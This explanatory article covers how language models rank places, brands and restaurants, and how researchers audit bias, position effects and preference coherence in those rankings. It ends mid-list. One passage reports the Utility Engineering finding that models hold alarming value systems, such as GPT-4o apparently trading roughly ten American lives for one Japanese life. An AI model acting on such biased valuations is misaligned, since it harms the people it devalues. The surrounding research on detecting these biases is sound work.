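# Bias in language model rankings and "best of" lists

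## How a language model comes to rank things

A language model is a program that produces text. People use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to find the best restaurants or universities. If someone asks for the five best things to see in Rome, the chatbot usually replies within seconds with a numbered list that looks reasonable. Researchers who study bias in these lists want to know which items appear, which never do, and why.

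The request about Rome doesn't say whether "best" means the most beautiful, the most historically important, or the easiest to visit with children. It also doesn't say how long the visitor has or what they have already seen. If the user doesn't supply a standard, the answer will still use one, which is called its *implicit criterion*. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes a model's reply about cities for art lovers. For Rome, the reply first lists the Colosseum, the Pantheon and Vatican City, adding that all of them are UNESCO World Heritage Sites, and then lists the Galleria Borghese and the Capitoline Museums. An ancient amphitheatre is an odd first suggestion for someone who asked about art. The order seems to depend more on fame than on art, though a single reply is weak evidence.

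Ranking sights is a fairly mild case, because although nobody can prove that the Pantheon is better than the Borghese, a tourist office can at least count visitors. Philosophy departments offer more to measure, such as publications, citations and where graduates find jobs, but they also have long-standing reputations that may not match those measurements. A request to rank a group of people by friendliness, given only their names, faces or nationalities, provides no evidence of friendliness, so any ranking must rest on something else. Kerche, Zook and Graham grade their questions in a similar way in *The silicon gaze*, a large audit of how ChatGPT compares places. "Where are there better vibes?" is highly subjective, "Where are people smarter?" has some loose connection to existing statistics, and asking which country has the fastest-growing tech sector has a fairly well-defined answer. *LLMs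 Contain Multitudes* (2026), which re-tests part of that audit on five models, keeps four subjective questions and adds two objective ones as a baseline.

Good counts of "best of" requests are hard to find, but chatbot use in general is well documented. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information, and six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so a person who never opens a chatbot may still be reading a model's list. Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* reports that 24% use chatbots every day and 51% don't use them at all. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users worldwide and that "asking" is the largest category of use outside work.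 Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that search-like queries on ChatGPT are now about one-fifth of Google's volume. This figure is OpenAI's own count, which Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, says includes each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. Southern adds that traffic data show a different result.

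### From training text to a list

A search engine sorts existing pages, whereas a language model generates new text by predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. After the unfinished sentence "The most famous sight in Rome is the", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, with a high one for "Colosseum", a lower one for "Pantheon" and almost none for "refrigerator". The program picks one, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It produces a list in the same way, so the second item is a likely continuation of text that already contains "1. The Colosseum", and each later item likewise depends on the text before it. The procedure does not require a table of Roman sights with scores or a step that sorts them.

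A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into each pick. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely piece of text, so the same request gives nearly the same answer every time. For this reason, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) used that setting for their audit of restaurant recommendations in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*. Ordinary chatbots generally allow some chance, which is one reason two people can get different lists from identical questions.

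The probabilities come from training. Developers have the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers whenever the prediction is wrong. The model ends up with a detailed record of which words tend to appear together. Kerche and colleagues give the example of two places, one of which appears near the words "beautiful skyline" ten times as often as the other. The model will rank the first as more beautiful, whatever the two skylines look like. Web text also covers famous attractions far more than obscure ones, as *Behavior-Mining, Generative Conversations, and Collaborative Advisory* (2026) notes in a discussion of travel recommendations.

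Developers then adjust the model using human ratings of sample answers, shifting it towards the kind of answer that raters prefer, which tends to be helpful and inoffensive. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the best country in the world, it declined to name a winner and listed countries under several criteria. All the countries were high-income, and most were Western. Even when the model was told to choose, about 16% of the researchers' comparisons between countries ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common on insulting questions, such as whose people are uglier or more stupid, and rarest on matters like safety and political stability. The researchers strongly suspect that human ratings explain the pattern, but they could not confirm it because they had no access to the model's specifications.

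Many chatbots can now also search the web before they answer. The system adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, which provides newer information but doesn't remove the associations the model learned in training. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand recommendations, finds that answers favour popular brands just as strongly with search on as with search off. The paper attributes this to the model's memory, from which it can still recommend a popular brand even when it has fresh pages to draw on.

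### Selecting, ranking and rating

A request for the five best sights in Rome calls for selecting five from thousands of candidates and then ranking them. Selection determines which items are included, and ranking puts them in order. A ranking doesn't show the distances between items, so the first and second sights may be nearly tied, with the third far behind. Rating gives each item a value on a scale, so it can show distances and allows ties. Most of the harm can happen during selection. If the Galleria Borghese is left out, ordering the other five carefully won't correct the omission, and the user has no way to notice it.

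### Four ways of asking

An *open list* is a request, like the one about Rome, in which the model has to come up with the items itself. He, Steck and colleagues used this format early on, in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* (2023). They gave four models real conversations in which people asked for film suggestions, had each model write 20 titles, and matched the titles to a database. About 95% of GPT-4's titles had an entry in the film database IMDb, against 82% for the weakest of the four. The language models did better than recommender systems trained specially for the task, but they also showed popularity bias, which the researchers listed among the models' limitations.

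Requests for open lists are closest to what ordinary users type, and they show which items a model names without being given options. But they don't show why an item is missing. A restaurant may be left out because the model learned nothing about it, or because the model was trained on plenty of text about it but still ranks other places higher.

A *candidate list* narrows this down, because the user supplies the items and the model only chooses or orders them. Chen and colleagues put the same restaurant request both ways. In the open version, the model had to name ten restaurants in a given neighbourhood. In the other, it had to pick ten from the names and addresses of 100 real venues nearby. The model can't have left out a listed venue because it failed to think of it, but it may have done so because it knew nothing about the venue beyond its name and address. A candidate list also can't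 show what the model would have suggested unaided, and the order of the candidates can sway the choice. Users do ask in this way, though. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) presents a model with the hotels available in a city and ends with a question such as "Which one should I book?", in nine wordings so that no single phrasing drives the result.

A *pairwise comparison* requires the model to choose one of two items. Kerche and colleagues asked questions of the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" and added an instruction that ended "You have to pick one." They asked about every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. For 197 countries, each question took 197 × 196 = 38,612 requests. The whole audit, which also covered states, cities and neighbourhoods, took 20.3 million requests to GPT-4o-mini in the spring of 2025. To turn the answers into a ranking, they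 gave a country one point for each rival it beat in both orders and subtracted one for each rival it lost to in both. If each country in a pair won when named first, neither scored. A country's total could range from −196 to 196.

Comparing items in pairs reaches those that an open-ended list would never include, since Chad and Brunei come up exactly as often as France. Its weakness is that it produces a complete ranking even when the model would not have offered one. The same model that gave a many-sided answer about the best country will, with the right instruction, rank 197 countries by how smart their people are. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of items. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* uses only 15 countries, which make 105 pairs, so that it can repeat each comparison 20 times.

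With a *numerical score*, the model rates each item by itself, answering a question such as "How friendly does this person look, from 1 to 10?" Scoring 197 items takes only 197 requests, and this is the only one of the four formats that directly shows how far apart the items are. But nothing fixes the scale. A model may give nearly everything a 7 or an 8, and an 8 under one wording may not equal an 8 under another. A score with a decimal place can also look like a measurement when there was nothing to measure, which matters most when the items are people.

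### Persona audits

So far this section has not considered who is asking. Researchers test whether that matters with a *persona audit*, in which they repeat one request with different invented user profiles and compare the answers. Chen and colleagues combined five income levels, eight age groups, two sexes and four kinds of residence, from local to tourist, which gives 320 profiles for every neighbourhood. Every income level occurs equally often with every age, sex and kind of residence, so age cannot explain a difference between the answers for rich and poor profiles. The hotel audit uses short self-descriptions, such as "We are a family of four traveling with two young children", followed by a remark about the budget.

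Recommendations can differ between personas without being biased, since a family that mentions its budget should get cheaper hotels. Chen and colleagues tried to separate good service from presumption by adding the same generous budget to every profile. They had found 13 statistically significant differences between groups when no budget was stated, and eight remained after they added one. The restaurants recommended to the richest profiles still cost $13.30 more per transaction than those recommended to the poorest. Spending power cannot explain that gap, so the models must be relying on associations between wealth and taste. Users are unlikely to discover this from the answer. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which the user's identity changed which universities and neighbourhoods a chatbot recommended,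 while the chatbot's stated reasons obscured the change.

Invented profiles are limited because few people state their age and income bracket before asking about dinner. Real conversations contain more hints about the user, but each hint is weaker.

### Reading the numbers

A *correlation*, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities move together. It ranges from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise steadily together). Chen and colleagues measured how often a model named nonexistent restaurants in each neighbourhood, with and without web search. The two sets of rates had a correlation of *r* = 0.88, so neighbourhoods with high error rates without search mostly had high error rates with it too. This doesn't show whether search reduced errors overall, because *r* could be just as high if search had halved the error rate everywhere.

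A *regression coefficient* gives the change in an outcome when one factor rises by one unit and the other factors in the equation are held constant. *The Popular Get More Popular* measures how a brand's share of mentions changes with its popularity, and finds a coefficient of 0.98 when the request has no persona and 0.80 when it has a basic buyer persona. A coefficient of zero would mean that popularity made no difference, so the persona weakened the link between popularity and mentions by about a fifth.

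When the outcome is yes or no, a coefficient usually describes a change in the odds. Chen and colleagues studied what predicts whether a restaurant on the candidate list is recommended to anyone at all. The coefficient was 0.330 for the restaurant's number of Yelp reviews and 0.023 for its Yelp rating. A one-unit increase on the review scale therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.330, or about 1.39, and a one-unit increase on the rating scale multiplies them by about 1.02. The size of a unit depends on how the researchers scaled each variable. A coefficient alone does not establish a cause, because a restaurant with many reviews may differ from other restaurants in ways that the equation leaves out.

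A *95% confidence interval* shows how far chance could have moved a result. If someone repeated a study many times on fresh samples and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. On average, 41.5% of the restaurants on Chen and colleagues' candidate lists were not recommended to any profile, with an interval of 41.0% to 42.0%. The interval is narrow because the sample was very large. It accounts only for chance variation, not for whether findings about restaurants in five American cities also apply to sights in Rome.

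## The standard a model supplies when asked for "the best"

When someone asks a model which country has the best bread, "best" could mean the tastiest loaf, the widest variety, or the bread that most foreigners have heard of. A model that answers "France" has applied some implicit standard. Researchers can't look this standard up in a commercial model, so they infer it from the answers, but several standards often fit the same answers. France would come first by fame, by the volume of English-language food writing, and quite possibly by taste. To tell these apart, researchers need a case where the standards give different results, such as a country with excellent bread that few people have described in English.

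Models also fill other gaps in a request without making the assumption explicit. *Location Not Found* (2026) examines questions that don't specify a country. On average across models, 17.5% of responses gave the right local answer and then added unrequested American norms. Only 1.4% explicitly used the United States as a frame of reference.

The argument that a ranking exposes the implicit criterion is that when a question names no standard and the model still orders the items systematically, something in the model must determine the order. With this in mind, Kerche and colleagues included questions in their audit for which hardly any published ranking exists. Many league tables list the best countries for business, but few if any list the stingiest, so a model asked about stinginess can't just repeat one.

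The opening step of the argument holds better for some questions than others, depending on how much of the standard the question states. A question about life expectancy states its standard completely, so the answer shows only whether the model knows the figures. "Which country is safer?" states only part of its standard. The researchers chose that wording over a question about murders or robberies so that the model would have to decide what safety means. A question about which country has "better vibes" leaves almost the whole standard to the model. The argument is therefore strongest on vague questions, where nobody can show that an answer is wrong.

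### An audit of 311 questions

Kerche and colleagues put 311 comparisons to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. The topics run from food and government to plain insults, such as which country has smellier people. The places came at four scales:

- 197 countries, meaning all UN members plus Kosovo, Palestine, Taiwan and Western Sahara
- 50 US and 27 Brazilian states
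- 91 US and 79 UK cities
- 73 neighbourhoods in New York, 51 in London and 38 in Rio de Janeiro

A question about countries takes 38,612 requests. Adding the pairs at the smaller scales brings this to 65,328 requests per comparison, or 20.3 million across all 311 comparisons.

The instruction to pick one place was in the developer's half of each request, which chatbot users never see. That half also required the model to answer "using just the name of the [geography]", with "No other output or information". The researchers chose the small model after a pilot in which its choices differed from those of the larger GPT-4o by about 3%, at a twentieth of the cost. The pilot used only one question, about which place is more LGBTQ+ friendly. Models can draw on many laws and surveys to answer that question, so the two models might agree less on questions about vibes.

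Because the scoring counts only wins and losses that hold in both orders, it can produce misleading ties. Take France, Peru and Chad, with invented answers to the bread question. The model picks France over Peru both times and France over Chad both times. Between Peru and Chad, it picks whichever one the question names first. The scores are then:

- France: 1 + 1 = 2
- Peru: −1 + 0 = −1
- Chad: −1 + 0 = −1

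Peru and Chad tie, though the model never judged them equally good. It only followed the word order.

The scores also don't show how strongly the model preferred one country to another. The audit ran at a temperature of 0.1, which turns slight preferences into near-certain choices. A temperature of T raises the odds between two answers to the power 1/T. If the model's probabilities favour France over Peru by 60 to 40, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.1 they become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and the model picks France 98% of the time. France then gets one point, the same as it would if the probabilities were 99 to 1. A map of 197 countries shaded by score can therefore make the model's preferences look much stronger than they are.

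### Five biases and their maps

*New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026) reports that ChatGPT usually favoured rich places in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, whether asked about intelligence, happiness or innovation. Much of Africa and the Middle East, along with parts of Latin America and the rest of Asia, ranked near the bottom far more often. The full paper calls this the "silicon gaze", after the "male gaze" of feminist film theory, and divides it into five overlapping biases.

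*Availability bias* is the advantage a place gets from having a lot of text that developers can easily collect. Most such text is in English and from rich countries. On the map for "better bread", France ranks first, and sub-Saharan Africa and the Arabian Peninsula rank low despite local breads such as kisra and bazin. The lowest ranks on this map and on a similar one for "more artsy" went to countries with small populations, such as Brunei and the Marshall Islands. Availability bias plausibly explains the low ranks, but a widespread opinion that French bread is good would put France first even without it.

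*Pattern bias* depends on what the text says about a place rather than on how much text there is. In the paper's example, the map for "smarter", every high-income country is in the top group, along with China and India. All African countries except Tunisia and South Africa are in the middle at best, and Chad is last. Kerche and colleagues argue that the ranking reflects how often phrases like "smart Finns" occur online rather than educational statistics. The same question about Brazilian states put São Paulo, the Federal District and Minas Gerais near the top and Amazonas and Maranhão far below. The northern and interior states have mostly mixed, Black or Indigenous populations, so the ranking also reproduces an old racial hierarchy.

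A model also has to condense many different sources into one short answer, and the researchers call the resulting loss of variety *averaging bias*. Iran ranks first on their map for "better poetry traditions". The model had little Persian text to learn from, and Western coverage of Iran is mostly about sanctions and politics, but Rumi and Hafez are famous enough to dominate the rest of the text about Iran. Nigeria ranks high for music because of a few stars, including Fela Kuti and Wizkid. Western Sahara ranks at the bottom for musicians, which the researchers attribute to the scarcity of online material about Sahrawi guitar music.

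These cases expose a weakness in the typology. It uses scarce text to explain both why Western Sahara came last and why a few poets could put Iran first, so it would have fitted the opposite results too. It needs a way to predict when a thin record will help a country and when it will hurt. Iran's first place may also just be a reasonable answer.

*Trope bias* is the repetition of familiar clichés that aren't hateful enough for safety training to remove. ChatGPT ranks Costa Rica as the country with the best "vibes", and the researchers think this is almost certainly because travel writers love its slogan "pura vida". It ranks North Korea as having the worst vibes and as the stingiest country. Kertai's *Mapping ChatGPT's Comparisons of Places* describes maps that the Washington Post made from the same data, on which Chicago and New York rank highest for pizza.

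Kerche and colleagues found that when they asked where people are more beautiful, the model favoured areas of New York, London and Rio with more white or more affluent residents. When they asked where people are uglier, more ignorant or smellier, it ranked those areas lower. This rules out the explanation that the model simply names well-known neighbourhoods whatever the question, since those neighbourhoods would then have ranked at the top for ugliness too. The results don't show whether race or money drives the ranking, because the two overlap heavily in all three cities.

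*Proxy bias* is the closest of the five to an implicit criterion in the strict sense. The model replaces a quality that is hard to measure with one that people count. The United States and Israel score high on the map for "entrepreneurial spirit", and the researchers suggest that the model is using start-up counts and venture capital as proxies. Street traders and informal businesses hardly appear in such figures, so countries that depend on them look unenterprising. In the ranking of US states for a "happier population", the Pacific coast and New England are at the top and the Deep South is at the bottom, which resembles a map of income or life expectancy.

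That resemblance is a judgement by eye. The researchers call their discussion interpretive and leave the comparison with outside measures to later papers. That comparison would be easy to make for entrepreneurial spirit. If venture capital per head predicted the ranking much better than the share of people who run their own business, that would strongly support the proxy explanation. Until someone tests this, the maps are good evidence that the model's answers form patterns, but weaker evidence about which standard produces them.

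### Checking the order against something outside

An earlier experiment did include an outside measure. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate 2,000 populated locations around the world on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Each request gave a location's coordinates, address and nearby places, followed by a topic. Some topics, such as population density and rainfall, had known answers. Five had no defensible answer: the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic.

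The researchers compared the ratings with the infant survival rate, a stand-in for living standards, using Spearman's ρ, which measures how closely two rank orders agree. For ratings of intelligence, ρ was 0.67 for Gemini Pro, 0.65 for Mixtral and 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 2. Infant survival predicted the ratings on these personal topics better than population density or night-time lighting did, so the standard behind the ratings seems to have more to do with prosperity than with how many people live in a place.

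Manvi and colleagues also included a control, which the later audit lacks. To test whether any request to rate places produces the same rich-to-poor order, they asked models about things that barely vary with geography, including residents' body temperature and the flux of solar neutrinos. The models showed little agreement on these but agreed strongly on likability and morality, with low ratings concentrated in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. So the order isn't a by-product of the rating format, and the second step of the argument looks sound for these models.

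Its strength varied enormously, though. The researchers defined a bias score as

B = ρ × MAD × a²

where ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of requests that the model answered. A model can score zero by rating every place alike, by rating at random, or by refusing. On morality, Gemini Pro scored 0.77 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.01. Gemini's ρ was 0.63, so its ratings must have strayed from their mean by at least 0.77 / 0.63, or about 1.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly every place the same rating.

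Manvi and colleagues also looked at the probabilities behind GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Instead of taking the most likely first digit, they averaged all the possible digits, weighted by probability. The correlation between morality ratings and infant survival then rose from 0.10 to 0.55. The model did rate some places above others, but by margins too small to change most of the printed ratings. Someone who asked it to rate two towns would probably have seen identical scores, but a forced choice between them could have produced a winner based on that tiny difference.

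Some models avoid giving an order. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions to ten models in mid-2024, each asking for a choice between two equally matched people or groups from different regions. One question asks whether to interview a job candidate from India or one from the UK. GPT-3.5 chose a region in 95 cases, GPT-4o in 58 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25. The paper treats every choice as bias, which goes too far, because a model that chose at random each time would get the worst possible score without favouring any region. The counts do show that models differ a good deal in how often they supply a standard at all.

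*It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of geopolitical bias in 14 models, checks how much of a model's likely output a forced choice captures. It adds up the probabilities that the model gives to the two permitted answers, "A" and "B". The sum was at least 0.97 for 11 of the models, but 0.55 for the chat version of Llama 3 in English. A ranking built from A and B alone would have left out almost half of the probability in that case. Kerche and colleagues had only the models' final answers, so they could not run this check on their rankings.

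### One standard or several

OpenAI objects to the audit on similar grounds. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries*, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT is "designed to be objective by default and to avoid endorsing stereotypes". The spokesperson added that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how it behaves now.

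The researchers had already conceded in their paper that forced choice suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of debiasing, and that the model they tested keeps changing. They also argue that requests sent by software through OpenAI's interface are a normal way to use the system. Their open question about the best country produced a similar pattern without forced choice, though they asked it in only one conversation.

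The complaint about older models is harder to answer from the audit itself, because GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old. The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, which tests five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4. It covers seven countries in the Global North (broadly, the industrialised world) and eight in the Global South. Its subjective questions are about vibes, beautiful people, cooler people and interesting culture, and its objective ones are about democracy and life expectancy.

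Unlike GPT-4o-mini, three of the five models favoured the Global South on the subjective questions: Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen. Claude preferred Nigeria to each of the other 14 countries for cooler people, and India to each of them for interesting culture. These questions don't call for a ranking, so the preferences still reflect an implicit criterion. But it differs from the one that the silicon gaze describes, and it counts against the view that favouring rich Western countries is built into every model trained on web text. The preferences also don't follow the developer's nationality, since Claude and Llama-3.3-70B are both American and Llama-3.3-70B favoured the Global North.

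The repeat also gave the models different jobs to do. In one version the bare question stood alone. In the others, the model had to make its choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. The researchers measured the lean as the average rank of the Southern countries minus that of the Northern ones. Zero means that the two groups are evenly mixed, and 7.5 means that every Northern country ranks above every Southern one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the results were:

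| Task | Lean on subjective questions | Lean on objective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 2.68 | 7.50 |
| News article | 2.61 | 7.50 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 7.50 |
| Video script | 0.67 | 7.50 |

The objective column doesn't change because democracy indices and mortality statistics determine the answers. When the question leaves the standard open, changing the task removes three-quarters of the lean. All five models were further north on the bare question than on their average across tasks. An audit that asks bare questions, as Kerche and colleagues did, therefore probably measures a model near the northern end of its range.

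These figures come from a version in which the model could write out its reasons before choosing. When Llama-3.3-70B had to answer at once with no explanation, as in the original audit, its lean on the bare subjective questions was 3.35 instead of 2.68. So OpenAI has a point about the format, which seems to have made this model's lean about a quarter larger but didn't create it.

Something in the model must affect the ranking, because an answer can come only from the model and the text it receives. But the evidence is mostly against the stronger claim that a model applies one standard to every question. Even GPT-4o-mini didn't use a single scale from good places to bad ones. Axios reports that it ranked Chicago among the top ten US cities for fashion and fifth for food, but in the bottom ten for friendliness. It ranked San Antonio first for hospitality but low for education, according to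 Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Antonio*. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split between tasks. Models associated Western industrialised countries with credibility, but on a task about breaches of international law they marked down powerful states, Western or not.

It's also unclear which stage of training puts the standards there. Kerche and colleagues blame centuries of uneven documentation, which would place the cause in the training text. *It's the humans, not the data* instead traces geopolitical bias to post-training, when developers shape how a model answers. Its questions concern conflicts between states, not bread or beauty, and it can't rule out earlier biases that multiple-choice questions fail to reveal. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the effect of the writing task appeared in models with different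 designs from three countries, so the researchers suspect that it comes from the original training text.

Their experiment can't distinguish between two explanations, because both would produce the same rankings. A model that prefers Nigeria in a video script may be applying a different standard of coolness, or it may be predicting what the audience of a video blog would like to hear. In the second case, the model is guessing the user's standard, and a few words about who is asking and why could change that guess.

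## Whether a forced ranking shows a stable preference

If a few words of context can change which country a model calls coolest, the model may have had no view on coolness until someone asked. The strongest objection to reading rankings as hidden opinions is that an instruction such as "You have to pick one" may create the preference that the researcher then reports. A person forced to say whether Chad or Brunei has better bread will also name one, even if they have no opinion on the subject.

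Researchers can test the objection that a model makes up a forced ranking on the spot, because such a ranking should be easy to change. A stable preference should stay the same when someone repeats the question or reorders the options. It should also be *transitive*, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The model should still express the preference when it is allowed to decline. A ranking can pass one of these tests and fail another.

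### Repeating the question

Kerche and colleagues repeated questions from their audit of places and got the same answer 97% of the time. But they ran the audit at a temperature of 0.1 to make the answers more consistent, and at that setting even a slight leaning produces the same answer nearly every time. A model that favours one country 60 to 40 at a temperature of 1, as in the earlier example of France and Peru, names it 98.3% of the time at 0.1. The probability that two runs both name the favourite or both name the other country is then 0.983² + 0.017², or about 0.97. At a temperature of 1, the probability of agreement would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin. Real leanings must vary from pair to pair, but a repeat rate of 97% doesn't show that they are strong.

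Ordinary chatbots use more randomness than this, and they write whole lists. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports a test of how often the same list comes back, run by Rand Fishkin of the research company SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Hundreds of volunteers put 12 requests, on subjects from chef's knives to cancer hospitals, to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search features a total of 2,961 times. ChatGPT and Google returned the same set of brands less than 1% of the time, and the same brands in the same order less than 0.1% of the time. The volunteers kept their usual settings, so some of the variation may come from differences between their accounts.

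An exact match is a strict test, since one swapped brand makes a different list. A less strict measure is *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of five that share three items contain seven distinct items, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. *Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026) applied this measure to recommendations of cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali. Repeating a request word for word gave an average similarity of 0.45 on Gemini, 0.40 on Perplexity, 0.29 on GPT-5.2 and 0.22 on Claude. Rewording the request without changing its meaning lowered Perplexity's figure to 0.19 and Gemini's to 0.30. A retest two weeks later matched the first round about as well as same-week repeats matched each other, so most of the variation is chance rather than a change in the systems. Norly, a company that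 declares a commercial interest in the subject, produced the study.

Brand lists seem steadier than restaurant lists. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), the sets of brands from repeated runs have a similarity of 0.79 to 0.84, probably because an industry has a few famous brands, while the two areas of Bali have thousands of places to eat. Fishkin and O'Donnell's results fit this explanation, because the leading cloud computing providers appeared in most answers, but the recommended science fiction novels varied more.

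Fishkin and O'Donnell also asked 142 people to write their own request for headphones for a relative who travels. Hardly any two requests were alike, yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55% to 77% of the 994 answers. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) similarly finds that GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each included the brand it named most often in 70% to 76% of 207 responses, averaged over topics. So one list doesn't reliably predict the next, but the share of answers that include an item can be fairly steady. Whether an answer calls any product the best is less steady. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), repeating a product query changed this in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the system.

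### Swapping the order

A *position effect* is a change in the answer that comes only from the order of the options. Kerche and colleagues noticed an extreme form in their preliminary tests, where the first country listed always won on some questions. They don't report how many questions were affected. To correct for this, they counted only wins that held in both orders.

This remedy works against a pure position effect, but it makes different models look identical. For example, two models might compare the vibes of Portugal, Ghana and Japan. One always picks the country listed first in the question. The other ignores the order but has cyclic preferences, choosing Portugal over Ghana, Ghana over Japan and Japan over Portugal.

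| Pair | Always picks the first | Has a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal and Ghana | One win each, no points | Portugal +1, Ghana −1 |
| Ghana and Japan | One win each, no points | Ghana +1, Japan −1 |
| Japan and Portugal | One win each, no points | Japan +1, Portugal −1 |
| Total for each country | 0 | 0 |

A third model might treat the countries as equally good and pick the first one named because the prompt requires an answer. It would also give every country a score of zero, so the scores can't distinguish real ties from position effects. The answers for individual pairs can at least reveal the cycle, because its pairs have clear winners and those of the other two models don't.

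If a model settles ties at random, it picks the same country in both orders of a pair half the time, and the scoring counts this as a win. Across comparisons with 196 other countries, chance alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 10 points. Small gaps in the middle of the ranking therefore mean very little.

The two-order rule also discards real but weak preferences. At a low temperature, a country wins in both orders only if the model's preference for it is stronger than the position effect. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured both effects in money. They showed models two matched products, added a sales line to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the line "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" offset a 7.1% higher price when the product came first, but no increase when it came second. GPT-4o chose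 the first product in 56.3% of all trials and in about 65% of those where the sales line had little effect.

GPT-4o-mini, the model in the place audit, had a larger position effect. Without any sales line, being listed first was worth 14% of the price. The small model Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in about 97% of trials. When its choices are averaged over both orders, such a model picks each product about half the time, and Buecheler and colleagues warn that this can be mistaken for indifference.

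First place does not always help, so researchers cannot correct the results by assuming that it does. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which older models chose between two texts. The models chose the first text in 11% to 92% of cases, depending on the run, and in the median run the order alone decided 40% of the items.

Longer candidate lists make position bias worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) kept the wrong answers fixed and moved only the right one up and down the list. As the number of options grew, the models' choices depended less on where the right answer was and clustered near the top. Numbering the options backwards made no difference, so the models were favouring early positions rather than low numbers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports large position effects in AI shopping agents, with patterns that differ between models.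 A user who pastes in an alphabetical list of hotels may therefore give some hotels an advantage because of their names.

A model's ranking can depend on the order in which the options are listed. With two hotels, a user can check for this by asking twice and swapping the order, but ten hotels can be listed in 3,628,800 orders. Researchers can shuffle the list many times and average the results, whereas a user usually asks once.

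### Cycles and coherent preferences

Kerche and colleagues found that transitivity failed in every model they tested, so they asked about every pair of places instead of inferring some results from others. They don't say how often it failed, and a single cycle is enough to violate transitivity. If each answer were a coin toss, about a quarter of all groups of three places would form cycles, since two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A rate near 25% would suggest that the model had no preferences, while a rate near zero would leave the ranking almost intact.

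Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models are close to zero. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and required the answer "A" or "B". They asked in both orders and pooled the answers. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and fell below 1% in the largest. The researchers then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and modelled the probability that a model prefers x to y as

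P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal averages give 50%, and a wider gap gives a more certain choice. This single scale predicted the choices of larger models increasingly well. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models have acquired value systems, including some alarming ones. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

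Later work supports the finding of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted the same kind of scale to seven newer models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models that had to carry out whichever task they chose. Several models showed large position effects, which the researchers adjusted for statistically. Again, the more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences.

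Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, disagree that one scale is enough. They used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, then on any single noisy scale of the usual kind it should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. A result of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle. Seven models with downloadable weights broke the rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. Some also produced cycles. In a set of moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed an athlete rather than an executive and an executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

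Their explanation is that a model may combine several consistent rankings. Suppose that a model judges vibes by nightlife, weather or food, each a third of the time:

- Nightlife: Portugal, Ghana, Japan
- Weather: Ghana, Japan, Portugal
- Food: Japan, Portugal, Ghana

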